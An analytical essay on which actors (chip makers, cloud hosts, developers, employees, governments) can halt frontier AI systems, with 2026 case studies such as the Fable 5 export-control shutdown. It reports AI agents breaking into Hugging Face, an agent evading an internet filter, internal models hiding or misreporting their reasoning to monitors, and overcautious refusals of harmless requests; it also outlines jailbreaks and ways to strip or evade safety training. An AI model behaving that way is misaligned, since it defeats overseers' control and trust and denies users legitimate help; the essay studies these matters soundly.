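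Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and has no remote off switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance. Nvidia's obvious sanction is to stop selling to the customer or withdraw a commercial privilege. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia would therefore be enforcing a rule about installed chips by threatening the supply of new ones.

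### What a cloud host can see and cut off

Unlike a chip vendor, a cloud host runs the machines, so it can stop a customer's work within minutes by suspending the account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about 30, 20 and 13 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. These figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI, and smaller hosts that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, also rent out large clusters.

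*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of how hosts could help regulators. It proposes that hosts should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules against violators. Its central technical claim is that a host can tell whether a large job is training a model or serving one, and how much computing power the job has used, without reading the customer's data.

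*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) largely supports the idea that cloud hosts can detect AI training. Hosts already record the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network traffic and the power drawn for billing and fraud detection. Software trained on such indicators has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody in those tests was trying to hide a training run. Detection has not been systematically tested on customers who disguise a run as something else, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads the run over several hosts.

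A cloud host can monitor only its own machines, so a customer can stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work between companies or countries. A developer with its own data centre has no host. The proposed remedy is for hosts to check customers' identities, as banks do, and to raise a warning when a customer's chip-hours approach the threshold. This works within a single host, but hosts would have to share records to catch a customer that uses several.

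Governments can also restrict the use of chips that are already installed by regulating the hosts. The journalist Markus Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a US Commerce Department rule has applied to data-centre operators abroad since 19 November 2026. Under the rule, an operator may need a licence if it starts using advanced chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The operator can refuse the customer, so Nvidia doesn't have to disable the chips.

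### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. It was responding to a 6 August investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The investigation found that the unit was keeping a vast store of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company ordered a review by outside lawyers.

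On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity, continued. Smith said that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Those records contained evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

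That supports Heim and colleagues' claim that a host can learn much from its own records. It also shows that a host may not read them correctly. Microsoft had reviewed its dealings with the ministry earlier in 2025 and reported in May that it had found no evidence of a breach of its terms. It changed its view only after journalists told it where to look.

The customer seems to have lost little. The Guardian reported that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could act instantly on its own machines, but its refusal came 50 days after the article, which gave the customer time to leave. Moving a frontier model's training run would be harder than moving stored recordings, because few other hosts would have a large enough cluster free.

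### What refusal costs the suppliers

Suppliers lose revenue when they refuse to sell. Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Nvidia has fought hard against limits on its sales. In 2025 it led the lobbying that removed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

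Long contracts and shareholdings tie suppliers to particular developers. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. The next month, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips. A supplier that cut off one of these developers would lose a customer and reduce the value of its own investment or, in AMD's case, lose the sales that the shares were meant to secure.

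In the example on a line from 0 to 10, the developer's ideal point was 9 and the host's was 7. A large shareholding in the developer would move the host towards 9, and the closer it moved, the fewer of the developer's plans it would have reason to block. Shareholders can still raise an alarm, as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, did when it warned US officials about the model Fable 5. Stopping the model would have cost Amazon much more than giving the warning.

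Political pressure can change a chip maker's incentives. Nvidia introduced its tracking requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about how its chips had reached China. US authorities had already opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of smuggling (Megaspeed says it complies with export law). Nvidia had also stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could lawfully sell to China, and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

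## Can developers and their employees stop one?

A developer controls its own models more directly than any chip maker or cloud host does, because its managers decide whether to train, release and keep serving them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back systems of their own. Employees have much less formal power, but they have at least twice made the leaders of a major AI company back down.

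### Developers holding back their own systems

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

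On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

The researchers could warn, but OpenAI's leaders made the decision to pause training. One other body, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, could have forced a pause on them, because it can order a halt to a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that commitment when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. The committee's power would matter less for a model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI needed no outside approval to pause training and needs none to resume it.

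On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the company's next model, the initial stage of training, would start in January instead of November, though no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, as part of an effort to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention.

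Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes these steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them later. He calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Anthropic's board could overrule him. The company created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares, to elect most of that board, but the trust does not vote on training runs. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company to assess its safety practices, but management still decides whether to train.

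Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic lost as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year ago. Its investors seemed untroubled, since the share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though many things can move a newly listed share.

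In the example on a line from 0 to 10, a developer that pauses voluntarily has moved its own ideal point, perhaps from 9 to 5. Because it operates the model, it can act on the change without asking anyone. If a competitor pulls ahead, the developer can move back to 9 just as freely.

A developer that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be released safely. Some people in these debates want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because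 unreleased models were responsible for it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Developers can also refuse particular customers. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, had bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, 76 days later.

Cursor cannot overrule OpenAI, because the models run on machines that OpenAI controls. But it can offer its users models from other developers, so losing OpenAI would not cut it off from frontier AI. Microsoft's refusal to serve Unit 8200 had a similar limit, because the unit had time to find another supplier.

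### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic tried to control how a customer used its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts, which are largely undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance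 that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

Both limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still saw them as a veto. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he said the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

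The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It presented evidence that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

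The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the Act required malicious intent by Anthropic, but the majority disagreed.

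The second ruling leaves the exclusion in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

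Anthropic has kept its two limits, but the department has turned elsewhere. On the night of 27 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified network. He said that this agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The department still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic could refuse to approve two uses of its own model, but it could not veto the military's use of AI for them.

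Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Defense Department. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier whose product is critical to military missions should not reserve control over lawful uses of it. In a court filing covered by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials argue that no developer can keep a promise to build AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), ask whether the ruling's reasoning would also apply to a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a government customer for not paying.

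Thayer's worry about losing a tool in the middle of an operation is reasonable, but the department could have met it by replacing Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The designation also restricts other contractors' use of Claude in defence work, so any developer considering a similar refusal now has to expect more than the loss of one contract.

### Where employees' power comes from

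Belfield defines bargaining power in the standard way, as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. The bargaining power of AI companies' employees depends mainly on how scarce their skills are, how easily they can leave and how united they are.

Employees who refuse work have more leverage when their skills are scarce. Belfield argues that AI companies cannot operate with only a few staff and depend on people who are hard to replace. When he wrote, estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. He expected the supply of talent to grow, which would weaken employees' position unless demand grew as quickly.

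Employees who can easily find other work can threaten to leave. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. But few technology workers belong to a union, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements that limit what they can say in public, even after they leave.

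Cohesion matters because a developer can absorb one resignation more easily than a mass resignation. Belfield thought researchers' shared conferences and professional norms helped them act together, but he doubted this would last as the field grew. Outsiders can also apply collective pressure. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott the Korean university KAIST over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

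### Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

The 3,000 Google employees who signed the Project Maven letter were less than 4 per cent of a workforce of about 85,000, and only about a dozen people resigned. Management still let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Belfield points out that Google depends on the public using its services, so it is more sensitive to bad publicity than a company such as Palantir, which sells mainly to large clients.

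Palantir later became a main contractor on Maven and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system. The same year, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. The 2018 protest against Maven had changed Google's policy for less than seven years and had not ended the Pentagon's project. Two Google employees had warned in 2018 that protesting against one project after another would become "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

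At OpenAI the employees were far more united. On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

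OpenAI's board had the formal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving, and their departure would have left OpenAI almost empty. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. The revolt shows that employees can win, but here they overturned an attempt by the company's overseers to check its chief executive, so an employee veto restrains a developer only when the employees want restraint.

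### The 2026 letter

In July 2026 AI workers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked governments to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists a Bloomberg report that more than 1,100 people signed the letter and a report in The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed.

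The signatories of the Maven letter demanded that Google give up a contract, whereas the 2026 signatories directed their demand at governments. Their employers agreed with it, so the 2026 letter did not test whether employees could block anything. In Tsebelis's terms, management absorbed them. The letter may still have influenced the debate, and Amodei used almost the same phrase as the title of an essay that September. It is harder to credit the letter with OpenAI's pauses, which OpenAI linked to security failures.

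The anonymous employees who spoke to Mills in November were less satisfied. People with direct knowledge of the unreleased models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and employees of several frontier companies thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Because their views are further from management's, these employees could become a real constraint if they were willing to act together.

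### Does automation weaken employees?

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into its internal repositories in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. According to Fudan University's account of the company's document, engineers were merging roughly eight times as much code per quarter as in the same period of 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, people still wrote about 1.6 times as much as all the code merged in the 2024 period. But Anthropic also had more employees by then, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

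In September Anthropic published a second measure, which estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

Neither figure shows how many employees Anthropic could do without, which determines their power to block. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical employees and needs 800 of them to keep training and serving its models (these numbers are invented). If 201 leave, the work stops. If automation reduces the number it needs to 200, the work stops only if 801 leave.

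| Employees needed to keep working | Departures needed to stop the work |
|---|---|
| 800 | 201 |
| 500 | 501 |
| 200 | 801 |

Automation therefore makes cohesion among employees more important. A revolt by about 91 per cent of them, as at OpenAI, would succeed in all three cases, but a revolt by 30 per cent would stop only the first developer. Managers could also choose which 200 people to keep, and would presumably keep those least likely to object.

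In the short run, however, automation could make each remaining employee more valuable. If one engineer supervises work that eight used to do, and only a few people understand how a training run works, losing those few could be very disruptive. Employees keep this advantage only while the models need their supervision, and Claude's rising share of research suggests the advantage is shrinking. They could still warn others about what they see, as the people who spoke to Mills did, but that helps only if someone else can act on the warning.

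### Models that refuse

If AI replaces the employees who might refuse an improper order, developers could train the AI to refuse it instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) proposes that developers train models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove that need.

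The main objection is that the people best placed to misuse a model can also change it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Current models may be harder to alter, but a developer's leaders have the weights, the engineers and the computing power. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the company makes specialised ones.

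A model may also fail to detect that it is helping someone seize power, because that person could divide the work into ordinary tasks, such as writing software or analysing personnel files, and give each to a separate copy of the model. In a disputed election or a state of emergency, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and the model would have to judge between them with limited information.

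It is also difficult to test whether a model would refuse. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. A model could therefore pass every test and still help someone it should refuse, particularly if that person had secretly trained it to be loyal to them.

Refusals can also be mistaken. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit later treated refusals of this kind as evidence that Claude could be a risk to the military. A government that wants dependable tools will be wary of models that can refuse, and it can buy other models instead.

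The weight of these objections depends on who gives the orders. Trained refusal offers some protection against a customer or junior employee who cannot alter the model, but little against a chief executive who can have it retrained. The chief executive would still need engineers to retrain it, unless other models can do that work.

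## Can governments stop one?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, away from foreign nationals. That evening, three days after launching them, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It is also the clearest case so far of a government interrupting a frontier AI system that was already running.

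### The launch and the jailbreak reports

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a safety margin if a user got slightly past them.

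A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, either for one kind of behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or for a whole class (a universal one). Two groups made progress against Fable 5's safeguards. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on launch day that his team had built a jailbreak within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, according to Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. The institute tests models but has no legal power to block their release. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them.

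Anthropic disputes that Amazon's finding mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce it. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

### Amazon's warning and the disputed request

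Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US government on Thursday 11 June. Accounts of how this happened differ, and all rest on unnamed sources. In *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), two people familiar with Amazon say that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Politico reported that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Amazon would not confirm any conversation, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026).

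Amazon could have stopped offering Fable 5 on its cloud, but customers could still have used the model through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. By passing on what it knew, Amazon triggered a response from an actor that could stop the model everywhere.

Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and Amodei spoke with Bessent, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in three calls. The two sides disagree about what happened:

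- **Official claim, on the record.** David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote the next day that Amodei had "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model".
- **Official claim, unnamed.** A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Another official said the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability.
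- **Unnamed source on Anthropic's side.** A person familiar with the company's position said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat.
- **Company claim.** Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

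These accounts are closer than they sound. Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that officials had misunderstood a narrow bypass, and Anthropic said publicly that such a finding should not lead to a recall. Officials who wanted a fix or a withdrawal would probably have heard that as a refusal. The more important dispute is whether officials gave Anthropic enough time and evidence to do anything else. No document settles that, though the order supports the company on one point.

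### The directive

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Lutnick, and Bloomberg saw a copy. Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He gave no reason for the restrictions.

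The legal instrument is an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence, without writing a rule for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two claimed sources of authority. One is a power in a 2018 law to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

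Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had previously controlled a model's weights or source code, but not the model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The department had also never before used a regulation about particular adversaries to require a licence for every foreigner.

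Lutnick could act on such a doubtful reading because overruling him is difficult. Congress could cancel the directive by law, but it would need the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The veto players who make American legislation hard to pass therefore gave the Commerce Secretary more discretion, meaning more room to act before others can agree to overrule him.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

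The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models. But under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so a user's location did not determine whether they were allowed access. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address or a payment card does not show a person's citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software. For example, Legion, an American company that makes tools for lawyers, had developers in Canada. With the order already in force and criminal penalties possible, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

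The government's power to interrupt the model therefore depended partly on the fact that Anthropic had not verified its users' citizenship. A developer that had done so could have kept serving Americans, though it would still have lost its foreign customers and the work of its foreign staff.

### How access returned

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

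The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Neither side has published a written agreement, so what is publicly known about the terms comes mostly from Anthropic.

The first term was technical. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model now refused basic questions in biology.

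Anthropic also made four commitments:

1. It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release.
2. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
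4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, so it is unclear how much of this resulted from the shutdown. None of the four requires Anthropic to wait for an official's approval, so the government gained a chance to look before release but not the right of prior consent.

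The official account gives the government a larger role. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre did say that about the old safeguards, the case for the shutdown looks weaker.

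### What the shutdown did to the bargaining

Before the directive, Anthropic was like the developer in the 0-to-10 example when the status quo was 9, with no reason to agree to withdraw Fable 5. Lutnick's letter moved the status quo to 0 (no deployment), or close to it, without Anthropic's agreement. After that, the models could return only with the government's consent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the government's ideal point was 4. With the status quo at 0, it accepts anything up to 8, and Anthropic accepts anything above 0. The result is 4 if the government makes the offer and almost 8 if Anthropic does. Even the second result is better for the government than the 9 it started with, which it had been unable to change through negotiation. The shutdown helped the government mainly by changing what would happen if the two sides failed to agree.

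On 12 June the government acted as agenda setter by offering Anthropic a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the model. It is harder to tell who set the agenda in the later talks, because Anthropic designed the classifier and drafted at least some of the commitments. The result was closer to 8 than to 4, with Fable 5 back on sale worldwide with a stricter filter. The government may have bargained badly, or it may never have wanted much more. Sacks had said on 13 June that the administration hoped to see Fable 5 return to general release. Ganghof's warning applies here, because inferring the government's ideal point from the deal it accepted would prove nothing about the theory.

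Delay, which the basic model ignores, hurt both sides. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and Bove notes that buyers would worry about the government being able to switch off its models. Co-founder Tom Brown and head of public policy Sarah Heck took over the main discussions from Amodei, according to unnamed sources in a Wired report cited in Thubron's *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*. The directive had also cut off America's allies as well as its adversaries. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that this damaged the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad.

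The courts never decided whether Lutnick had the authority. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*), but dropped the case once the models were back (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A judge can suspend an order provisionally within days, but a full ruling takes much longer. Judge Lin ruled the Pentagon's supply chain designation unlawful almost six months after it was made (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). An interruption of less than three weeks can end before any court has ruled on it, and the Commerce Department remains free to try the same thing again.

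### GPT-5.6 Sol and the power to choose customers

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. It asked developers to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) reports that the order explicitly did not require licensing or preclearance.

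OpenAI was the next developer to launch a major model. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, it announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that officials individually approved about 20 partners. Altman called the restriction "bad news", and OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

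On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the decision formalised government approval for the release of frontier models.

No law obliged OpenAI to accept, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused. The restricted release lasted 12 days, and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. On a rough calculation, if a day of each did equal harm to the developer, OpenAI should accept the delay if it thought the chance of a similar shutdown was above 63 per cent (12 divided by 19). But withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is worse than launching it late. If a day of shutdown does three times as much harm as a day of delay, the threshold falls to 21 per cent (12 divided by 57). A government that has interrupted one model can therefore gain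 something close to the power to approve the next one before release, simply by asking.

In July the government's role seemed to expand. CNBC reported on 17 July that officials were deciding which companies could have early access to the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the article. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners. A new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of this. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* covers the same CNBC report, so it is not independent confirmation.

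A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the government does not approve releases and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, 17 days earlier, that the government had worked to approve Fable 5. The two statements could both be accurate if there is no formal approval process but companies don't release models without officials' informal approval. In that case the administration is an informal veto player, like the interest groups and armies that Tsebelis counts as veto players in individual cases. Unlike a licensing body, it can also deny responsibility for a refusal.

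In its 12 June statement objecting to the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress has not created such a process.

### What other governments can do

| Authority | Must agree before release | Can stop a running model | Can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
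| US Commerce Department (export-control letter) | Only for models named in a letter | Yes, if the developer can't separate foreign users | Only by excluding foreign staff |
| European Commission | No | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Chinese internet regulator | Yes, for public services | Yes | No |
| California and New York (frontier AI laws) | No | No | No |
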